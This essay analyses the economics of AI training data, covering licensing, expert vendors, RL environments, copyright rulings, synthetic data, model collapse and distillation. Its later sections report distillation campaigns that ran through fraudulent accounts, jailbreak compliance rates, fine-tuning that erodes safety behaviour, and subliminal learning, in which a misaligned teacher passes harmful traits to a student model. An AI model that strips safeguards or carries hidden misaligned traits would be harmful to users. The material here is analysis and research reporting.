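AI labs pay publishers and websites to license existing content. They also pay experts, such as former loan officers, to write new examples and grade models' answers, and they buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments. These purchases differ greatly in price and in how long the buyer can keep rivals from getting the same benefit.

### Licences to existing content

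Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, is the easiest seller to study because it publishes accounts. Reddit's *Revenue* (2026), a note in its annual accounts, lists $140.0 million of "other revenue" for 2025, up from $15.2 million in 2023. This category overstates licensing income because it also includes premium subscriptions, as PPC Land's *reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in q3* points out. The revenue still to come from Reddit's long-term contracts, which are mainly licences, is a better guide. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected $118.9 million of that revenue in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027, so the main deals probably run out around the start of 2027.

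Licensing is a small part of Reddit's revenue. On its July 2026 earnings call, Reddit (2026) reported $43 million of other revenue for the second quarter, against $762 million from advertising. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) puts other revenue at $48 million for the third quarter, about 5% of the total.

Reddit's shares fell 21% on July 31, the day after the call. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to the absence of a new licensing deal, but an analyst on the call told Reddit's executives that the stock was falling because investors saw a "user problem". The shares fell another 29% on October 30, after Reddit reported slower growth and forecast weak sales (Slashdot, *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%*, 2026). The July fall is therefore poor evidence of how much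 investors think the data is worth.

Selling the data can also reduce advertising revenue. When Google answers a question by summarising Reddit posts, fewer people visit Reddit and see its advertisements. Reddit has warned that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 if search engines keep sending it fewer visitors. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* suggests that Reddit might give up Google's licence, worth roughly $60 million a year, for this reason. Insider Monkey is a stock-tips site, so the claim needs caution, but the arithmetic is plausible. At the third quarter's rate, losing 2% of its advertising revenue would cost Reddit about $68 million a year.

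News publishers face the same trade-off. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) is an interview with Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who has logged 99 deals. The best known is News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, worth $250 million over five years. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of deals and lawsuits, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). Its November update includes a News Corp deal with Meta for up to $50 million a year and an OpenAI deal with the publisher of the Times of India that could be worth about $5 million a year.

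The big sellers sell to more than one lab, so a lab that signs a deal with them gets material that its rivals can also buy. News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta, Reddit with Google and OpenAI, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha with Google and OpenAI.

The right to train is also becoming less central. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included it, and that roughly 40% to 50% of deals now emphasize training. A deal can include training rights without emphasizing them, so the real decline may be smaller. Labs increasingly pay to look up current content when a user asks a question. Yelp's deal with OpenAI, for example, lets users request a quote from a plumber through a button in the chatbot's answer. Kelly does not think training deals are finished, and says the labs have not run out of material.

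### Why licences stay cheap

One reason data owners don't charge more when data is scarce is that web text is not the data in shortest supply. Reddit held 26 billion posts and comments in July. If the average one is 40 tokens long, that is about 1 trillion tokens, and all the buyers together pay about $119 a year for every million. If an expert writes 1,000 tokens of worked solution in an hour and a lab pays $150 for it, the price is $150,000 per million tokens, more than a thousand times as much. The gap would remain even if both sets of assumptions were off by a factor of several.

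Sellers also lose little by licensing their data, apart from traffic. A newspaper has already paid its reporters, so nearly all the licence fee is profit. Kelly thinks that $50 million a year could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn. A publisher in that position will accept far less than its archive cost to produce.

Many labs have probably already trained on a site's old pages, so a new licence mostly buys recent posts, reliable access and protection from a lawsuit. One publisher's archive is also a tiny part of the public web, so a lab that cannot agree on a price can usually do without it.

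Low licence prices are therefore evidence against a general shortage of text, but they are a poor measure of the gaps in coverage. The banks and utilities that turned the labs down hold the records that would fill those gaps, and because they will not sell, those records have no market price.

### Paying experts for new data

Labs commission new data through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers. According to SemiAnalysis, an expert designs a task and writes the expected solution, often with a rubric, a checklist for grading other answers. Contracts typically last at least three months.

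Mercor shows how fast the business has grown. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 91% came from companies that develop AI models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. The Information took these numbers from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises them in Chinese. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

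About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts. If an expert earns $100 an hour, a lab pays about $150. Wages therefore make up most of the price, and a lab with ten times the budget gets roughly ten times the hours. Very large buyers can avoid paying some of the vendor's margin by hiring directly. OpenAI is building its own team for this, and xAI has recruited its own tutors from the start.

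A lab normally keeps the solutions it commissioned. It has much less control over the people and methods behind them, since a doctor who wrote cases for one lab can write similar ones for another unless a contract forbids it. Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs, and now also ordinary companies and developers of open models. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), presents this as a strength in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Foody is referring to labs and businesses, but the same reasoning applies to rival labs that share a vendor.

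Followers can buy from the same companies as the leaders. SemiAnalysis thinks that Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such RL environments played a huge part in improving their models, including Kimi K2 Thinking. If that is right, these labs bought some of their progress from much the same vendors as the American leaders. Chinese investors are also trying to set up local vendors that would charge less. Later buyers may also pay less because the first customer has already paid the vendor to work out how to build the data.

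### Buying RL environments

The simplest environments are copies of websites. For example, a vendor hires programmers to reproduce a food-delivery site, and the lab trains an agent to order from it. SemiAnalysis puts the usual price at about $20,000 per website and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A lab can reuse the copy for every later model without paying again. Other vendors build working imitations of office software such as Slack and Salesforce and link them together, so the agent might receive a colleague's message during a programming task.

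More than 35 companies had entered this market by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They mostly keep their environments private and supply them under exclusive contracts. These contracts give a lab little lasting advantage because they cover only one copy of a website, and a rival can order its own copy from another vendor for a similar price.

A rival may not need a vendor for programming tasks. The SWE-rebench project started with about 450,000 code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. An automatic check kept only those that made a failing test pass without breaking anything else, which left 21,336 usable tasks, about 5% of the total. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 tasks drawn from GitHub. Private code is harder to get, and SemiAnalysis believes buyers have acquired defunct startups just for their code.

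Anthropic buys from more vendors than its competitors do. It works with more than a dozen at once, is often a new vendor's first customer, and sometimes advises vendors on building environments. SemiAnalysis suspects that it wants many interchangeable suppliers to drive prices down, with the vendors' investors covering part of the cost. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $20,000 each, that would pay for 50,000 copied websites, far more than a lab could want, so most of the money must have been meant for more elaborate tasks. Anthropic has not said how much it spent.

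Google has less need for some of these purchases because it owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets and can train agents on the real products instead of imitations. It has also tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy.

Opinions differ on whether any of this produces a lasting lead. The Information says the vendors lack a long-term moat and puts the smaller contracts at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Depue expects the vendors to consolidate, because the quality of their data varies massively and the good vendors will build reputations and networks of experts. He also expects the labs' models to grow less alike. He argues that the labs have until now trained on much the same internet data, and that OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity came from deliberately collecting data in those fields. That explanation is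 plausible, but a lab that buys data in a field usually also assigns researchers and compute to it, and he does not separate their effects from those of the data.

If the vendors really have no moat, the labs that buy from them probably get only a short lead.

### What happened when Meta bought into Scale AI

A lab can get around this by buying a stake in its supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Scale earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024 from many of the leading labs.

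Several of those labs mostly stopped using Scale because, according to SemiAnalysis, they did not want Meta to learn which data they were asking for most. A lab orders data where its model is weak, so its orders are a fairly good guide to what it plans to fix next. Meta gained some experienced staff, and Scale lost much of its business.

The labs that left do not seem to have suffered. Surge, Mercor and many small firms took over the work, and AI progress did not slow. Meta could not keep the supply from its rivals because the experts were free to work for someone else. The result might be different if a lab bought a company whose records nobody could reproduce, such as a hospital chain or a payments firm.

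Vendors can also lose customers through poor security. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a supply-chain attack in March 2026, and the two had not resumed by July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds training environments, a few months after the breach. In both episodes the labs cared about who could see their orders and data, and a lab's safety record played no obvious part.

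### Data spending beside a compute bill

Labs spend billions of dollars on data, but far less than they spend on compute. Depue estimates that they pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year, not counting internal work. Mercor's $2 billion and Surge's roughly $1 billion would make up more than two-fifths of that, so the estimate is at least consistent with what outsiders know about the biggest vendors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill.

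| Payment | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| News Corp's licence to OpenAI | about $50 million |
| Reddit's long-term contracts, mainly licences (2026) | $118.9 million |
| All labs' spending with data vendors | about $7 billion |
| OpenAI's compute (2026) | $50 billion |

OpenAI plans to spend about seven times as much on compute as the whole industry pays data vendors. The revenue Reddit expected in 2026 from its long-term contracts would pay for about 21 hours of OpenAI's compute.

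Anthropic's compute bill reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, or about $2.7 million an hour. At five hours each and $150 an hour, 10,000 expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would cost $7.5 million, less than Anthropic spends on compute in three hours. The billion dollars that Anthropic discussed spending on environments would pay for about two weeks of compute.

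Depue forecasts that data spending will pass $100 billion a year by 2030. To reach that, spending would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026. That is possible, given how quickly Mercor has grown, but the forecast depends on labs continuing to need data at the current rate and finding enough of it to buy.

### The legal price of unlicensed data

A lab can also take data without permission and risk a lawsuit. Anthropic made the largest known payment for doing so. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

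In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but not its library of pirated copies. The three authors who had sued could take their claim over the pirated copies to trial.

American law allows damages of $750 or more per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 books that qualified, damages could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw any model.

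The ruling probably keeps licence fees for books low. A lab that can legally buy a used copy for a few dollars and scan it has little reason to pay the publisher much more. Labs cannot do this with a private database or a site that requires a login, because shops don't sell copies of them.

Other judges have been less favourable to AI companies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors had not produced good evidence that the training hurt their sales. But he added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Earlier that year, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. These are trial court decisions, which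 other courts do not have to follow.

Publishers have continued to sue AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI at the end of 2023, and in September 2026 Kelly still expected a settlement, probably before OpenAI goes public. USA Today's owner and more than 30 local newspaper companies, which together own 400 titles, are also suing OpenAI, according to Tobitt's November list. Canadian publishers are suing Anthropic. Folha ended its suit by signing a licensing agreement with OpenAI, so at least some of these cases serve as a way to negotiate a price.

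Reddit has taken a different legal route against the search company Perplexity, accusing it of conspiring with outside data scrapers to get around Reddit's access controls. A judge found the accusation plausible and refused to dismiss the case. If Reddit wins, website owners would have a stronger way to exclude labs that do not pay, whatever courts decide about fair use. Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging unauthorised scraping, which Anthropic disputed.

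### Which labs gain from buying data

Buying data gives rich labs a modest advantage and safety-focused labs almost none. Anthropic's safety practices don't limit what data it may buy, and vendors sell to any lab that can pay, including those with weaker standards. This market therefore provides little evidence for Premise 3, that safety-focused labs have different access to data.

Anthropic's record shows that a safety-focused lab may not be careful about copyright. A lab that did insist on licences would not fall far behind for that reason alone. Ten deals the size of News Corp's would cost $500 million a year, which is 1% of OpenAI's compute budget. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion, would find that harder to afford. Large companies can also survive legal mistakes more easily. Anthropic's settlement equals about three weeks of its compute spending in the spring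 of 2026, but nearly a fifth of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

However, a small lab can buy expert work and environments much more easily than it can match the leaders' supply of chips. Safe Superintelligence could spend $500 million on them and still have most of its money left. Anthropic spent a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but it secured exclusive contracts by approaching new vendors early.

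Money would matter more if labs bought whole companies for their records. Depue suggests that they could use their high valuations to do so, or run businesses at a loss to collect the data. A lab that owned an accounting firm would not have to persuade it to share its records, and rivals could not order the same data from another vendor. Only a handful of labs could afford many such purchases.

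## Synthetic data and training on another model's outputs

A lab that cannot buy the data it needs can generate it with a model. Synthetic data already makes up much of some models' training data, and labs with strong models and many chips can produce the best of it. A weaker lab can distil a rival's better model, training its own model on the rival model's answers, and so gain some of the rival's advantage.

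### How a lab makes its own training data

In the simplest pipeline, a strong model rewrites existing text. It might turn a rambling forum thread about a statistics problem into a clear question and a worked answer. In a more demanding pipeline, the model solves new problems, a check removes the wrong solutions, and the lab trains on the rest.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 equally hard mathematics problems with known answers, and its model gets them right on 30% of attempts. If the model tries each problem eight times, it will produce about 240,000 correct solutions and solve about 94% of the problems at least once. The lab doesn't need experts to read the solutions, because a program can compare the final answers with the known ones. The method also suits programming, where a computer can check the results too. Some solutions will reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but if they are written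 in a formal proof language, a computer can catch the errors by checking every line.

Legal advice has no such check. A lab can use a second model to grade the first one's advice, but if both were trained on the same sources, they may share misconceptions. Synthetic data therefore helps most in fields where data was already fairly plentiful, and least with the gaps in coverage that labs most need to fill.

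Few labs publish how much synthetic data they use. Microsoft did for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024).

| Source of pretraining data | Share of what the model read | Distinct tokens | Times the model read each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
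| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Ordinary web pages | 15% | 1,300 billion | 1.2 |
| Books and other acquired material | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Synthetic and rewritten text made up 55% of Phi-4's training tokens, counting repeats, but only about 18% of the distinct tokens. Microsoft found that using more synthetic text improved reasoning but hurt factual knowledge. Phi-4 also scored higher than its teacher, an OpenAI model, on science and mathematics questions, so a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it on some tasks.

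In 2025 Microsoft released a reasoning version of Phi-4. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* by Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, Microsoft trained it on 1.4 million questions about mathematics, coding and safety, with answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The set contained about 8.3 billion distinct tokens, under 3% of the amount of synthetic text in Phi-4's pretraining.

### Whether models degrade on their own output

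Researchers once worried that training models on model-generated data would ruin them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a new dataset. They trained the next version only on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

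When a model is trained on another model's outputs, rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every thousand passages, a sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on a sample that omits the fact cannot pass it on.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that labs do not throw away their old data. They compared replacing the dataset at every generation with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. In a linear regression, replacement makes the error after *n* generations *n* times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, the error grows only by a factor of

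1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language models, and with models that generate images and molecules, showed the same pattern.

A later theoretical paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), showed that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The synthetic examples in its analysis contain a systematic error that adding more examples does not remove. Labs can keep most such errors out by checking synthetic solutions, which is another reason synthetic data is safer to use in mathematics and programming.

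In *The Economics of Model Collapse*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026) retrained a model on web text for ten generations with different shares of synthetic text. The logarithm of the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, rose by about 0.181 × *t* × ρ², where *t* is the number of generations and ρ is the synthetic share. By this formula, after ten generations, a 10% share would raise perplexity by about 2%, a 50% share would raise it by 57%, and a 90% share would more than quadruple it. These numbers are rough because they come from one economist's experiment on one body of text.

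Labs therefore have a reason to keep human text, and collapse is not much of an obstacle for those that do. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mix of synthetic and human data. If human text gains value as AI-written pages fill the web, as Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov assumes, older collections should become more useful. But Common Crawl offers web pages from before ChatGPT to everyone, so no lab has them to itself. New human writing is easier to keep exclusive, and labs with many users receive it every day.

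### Why better data gets harder to make

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data a lab could easily get from human experts or from things that people have built. A skilled undergraduate's worked solution falls below it. A leading scientist's step-by-step record of how to design an experiment is roughly at the ceiling, as is an RL environment in which a model must rebuild complex real software.

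Labs have so far improved their data mostly by moving it closer to this ceiling. Filtering removes text that is far below it, and rewriting produces more text close to it. Paying former bankers to build financial models records their skills in a dataset. In each case the lab only has to extract skill that already exists.

Once a lab's model matches the best one available, the lab has no stronger model to copy. It could instead run its own model for a long time on a problem, keep the best result, and train the next model to produce equally good results faster. Running that next model for just as long could give even better results. This takes a lot of compute, and the lab has to recognise which results are better.

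That is possible in some fields, because setting and checking a hard problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask a model to find them from the product. Forethought points out that experts already build RL environments from which models learn to outperform people. It also acknowledges that data in many areas has been getting closer to the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the ceiling matters less than Forethought argues.

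The ceiling probably matters more in fields like negotiation, where an unfamiliar strategy can be judged only by its outcome. A lab would need either real negotiations or a simulation it trusts, and Reed doubts that labs can build such simulations.

### Why the strongest lab makes the cheapest data

A lab's cost for each correct solution depends on how often its model succeeds. If every attempt costs ten cents, a correct solution costs about 33 cents for the lab whose model succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and about $3.33 for a weaker rival whose model succeeds on 3%.

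Both prices are far less than the $750 that an expert might charge for five hours' work. The rival's bigger problem is that, with eight attempts per problem, its model would solve only 22% of the set, and it could learn most from the problems it missed. To match the leader's 94%, it would need about 94 attempts per problem, or nearly 12 times as much compute, and it probably has fewer chips than the leader.

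In fields with good automatic checks, a shortage of data becomes a shortage of compute and strong models. This favours OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over newer companies. Even without customers, Safe Superintelligence could use its billions to make synthetic data, but that data would cost more while its models were weaker than theirs.

The leading lab also sells access to the better answers its rivals lack. A rival can get an answer from the better model for about the cost of one attempt.

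### How distillation works in practice

Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation now mostly means prompting one model to write training data for another. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Distillation is legal and common; Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Gemini Flash. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

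AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

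The commercial campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a later accusation against Alibaba, whose traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

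| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | When Anthropic reported or observed them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | observed May to July 2026 |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against rubrics as well as produce answers, and used the grades as the reward signal for its own reinforcement learning (RL). Other labs may have collected tasks to use in RL. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

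If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which I am assuming, MiniMax collected about 26 billion tokens and Alibaba about 300 billion. Alibaba's total would be 2% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 3, so distillation of Claude cannot have replaced pretraining. But MiniMax's total is three times the data Microsoft used for Phi-4-reasoning, so these volumes are more than enough to shape a model's post-training.

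### The American advisory and the dispute over it

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

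The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3.

Few people deny that the distillation happens, but its importance is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data. Toner agrees that the evidence for it is strong but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. She warns against making policy as if Chinese advances rested only on theft. Sokhansanj (2026)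 argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an AI researcher argues on more technical grounds that synthetic data from a frontier model gives a lab an excellent starting point for teaching its model to reason, but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) supports the idea of a starting point, since small models in its experiments learned most when reinforcement learning (RL) followed distillation. Similarly, after training Phi-4-reasoning on o3-mini's answers, Microsoft added a short stage of RL on about 6,000 mathematics problems, and the model's score on a 2025 high-school competition rose from about 63% to 78%.

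I think the evidence supports Toner's position better than the agencies'. A lab cannot turn distilled answers into a strong model without its own pretraining, researchers and chips. The DeepSeek traffic in Anthropic's report is also surprisingly small for a company whose core method is supposed to be distillation, although Anthropic could count only what it detected on Claude. But a small amount of the right data can save months of experiments, and no public measurement shows how many.

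CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that a modest boost from distillation could lead to a larger advantage. Chinese developers keep the gains from each distilled generation, just as AI systems may be starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If that process accelerates, a lead of a few months could benefit a lab a great deal.

### What labs do about distillation

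Labs try to detect distillers, ban them and reveal less for them to copy. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. As with other kinds of misuse, a lab can detect this pattern only by comparing many conversations.

Many labs also hide the model's full reasoning or show users only a summary. In an Anthropic test reported by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second score is still strong, and the gap might shrink with further training. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that look effective just after distillation weaken after subsequent reinforcement learning.

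In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimates that its newer defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. New customers can no longer edit the history that some models rely on, a classifier blocks attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of an attack.

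This gives a rough test of the dispute. If distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027. But distillers can switch to models with weaker defences, so an unchanged gap would not settle it unless other American labs had done as much as Anthropic to block distillation.

The defences also cost Anthropic revenue and can cost honest customers money. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which it called meaningful revenue. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million, less than the company spent on compute in four hours in the spring. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean thousands of mistakes in every ten million honest requests, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September.

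*The Distillation Game* (2026) explains that every defence against distillation has a drawback, because the detailed answers, corrections and intermediate steps that make a model useful to customers also make it useful to distillers. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and might never find out why.

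Protection against distillation does not quite fit the definition of a safety practice. It serves Anthropic's commercial interest by making its products harder to copy, and it also serves safety if the copies are more dangerous than the original.

### How labs synthesise good behaviour

Labs also make synthetic data for safety training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, more than three-quarters of which were written by models.

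Anthropic's model answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it, up to four times. Anthropic trained a new version on the rewritten answers. That version then produced pairs of answers, a model picked the one that better followed a principle, and these choices became the reward signal for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but nobody had to label the harmful ones. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human judgements and gave fewer evasive replies.

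OpenAI used a similar idea in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). A model reads the company's safety rules and reasons about how they apply to a request. A second model grades the result, and OpenAI trains on the good examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the finished model has to recall them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the idea earlier, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The rate of misaligned answers in their tests fell from 45% to 9%.

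These methods are public and cheap compared with hiring people to read harmful text, so a developer that copies another lab's capabilities could add safeguards at modest cost. If it releases a model without them, it more likely gave safeguards low priority than lacked the data to add them.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, science adviser Michael Kratsios warns that distillers can deliberately remove security protocols. Safeguards may also be lost unintentionally, because a distiller who wants good code and reasoning has no use for replies in which the teacher model refuses to help with a weapon. If the training data contains no refusals, the student model has little to learn them from.

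A 2023 experiment suggests that distillation can weaken the safeguards a student model already has. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary, harmless instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and then tested them on 330 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 2 fully complied with 0.3% of the requests before the training and 16.1% afterwards. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

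Tests of Chinese models are consistent with this. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This does not show that distillation was the cause, because DeepSeek also chose how much safety training to do. Anthropic cites the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai) as an example of a company that distilled American models' cyber capabilities, but Zhipu's model would not necessarily have been safer if Zhipu had developed those capabilities alone.

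Some traits pass from one model to another trained on its outputs, even when they aren't visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any output that contained anything other than numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

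The team repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had it produce lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, and one recommended murdering a spouse. Students of a normal teacher gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

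The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever that output is about. This guarantee does not hold if the starting weights differ.

Moonshot and DeepSeek pretrain their own models, so distilling Claude should not pass on its hidden traits, good or bad. They can still copy behaviour that is visible in Claude's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive answers, probably to train its own model to avoid those subjects.

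Hidden transfer of traits is a greater risk within a lab, where one model often writes training data for another built on the same base. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, reportedly share a base. If an early model in such a series had a harmful trait that went undetected in testing, filtering its output for bad content might not keep the trait out of its successors. A lab could reduce the risk by generating data with a model from a different base, but its latest model is usually its best generator.

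## How a lab's market position affects the spread of safety practices

A data shortage could strengthen or weaken a safety-focused lab's market position. Premise 4 is that this would matter beyond the lab itself, because a lab's market position affects how far its safety practices spread. How true this is depends on the practice and on how it spreads.

### Five ways a practice spreads

Safety practices can spread when rivals copy them. In 2022, Anthropic published its method for training a model on written principles, and OpenAI later used a similar idea. To spread a method this way, a lab needs models close enough to the frontier to show that the method works on them, but it does not have to lead. Rivals have less reason to copy an expensive practice, such as a six-week release delay, because one lab's delay does not reduce what a delay would cost the others.

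Staff can spread a practice from one lab to another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no examples and his company benefits from the claim, but labs do compete hard for a small number of researchers. Employees can also act together. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Sutskever, whose company has no customers, added a supportive comment. To have influence through staff, a lab must be one that good researchers want to join, but it need not be the leader.

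Customers can help spread a lab's safety practice by demanding it from rivals, if the lab has enough business for rivals to notice the lost sales. But corporate customers mostly ask for practices that protect their own interests. In the dispute over data retention, they pushed both labs to guard customers' records, which made it harder to monitor for misuse.

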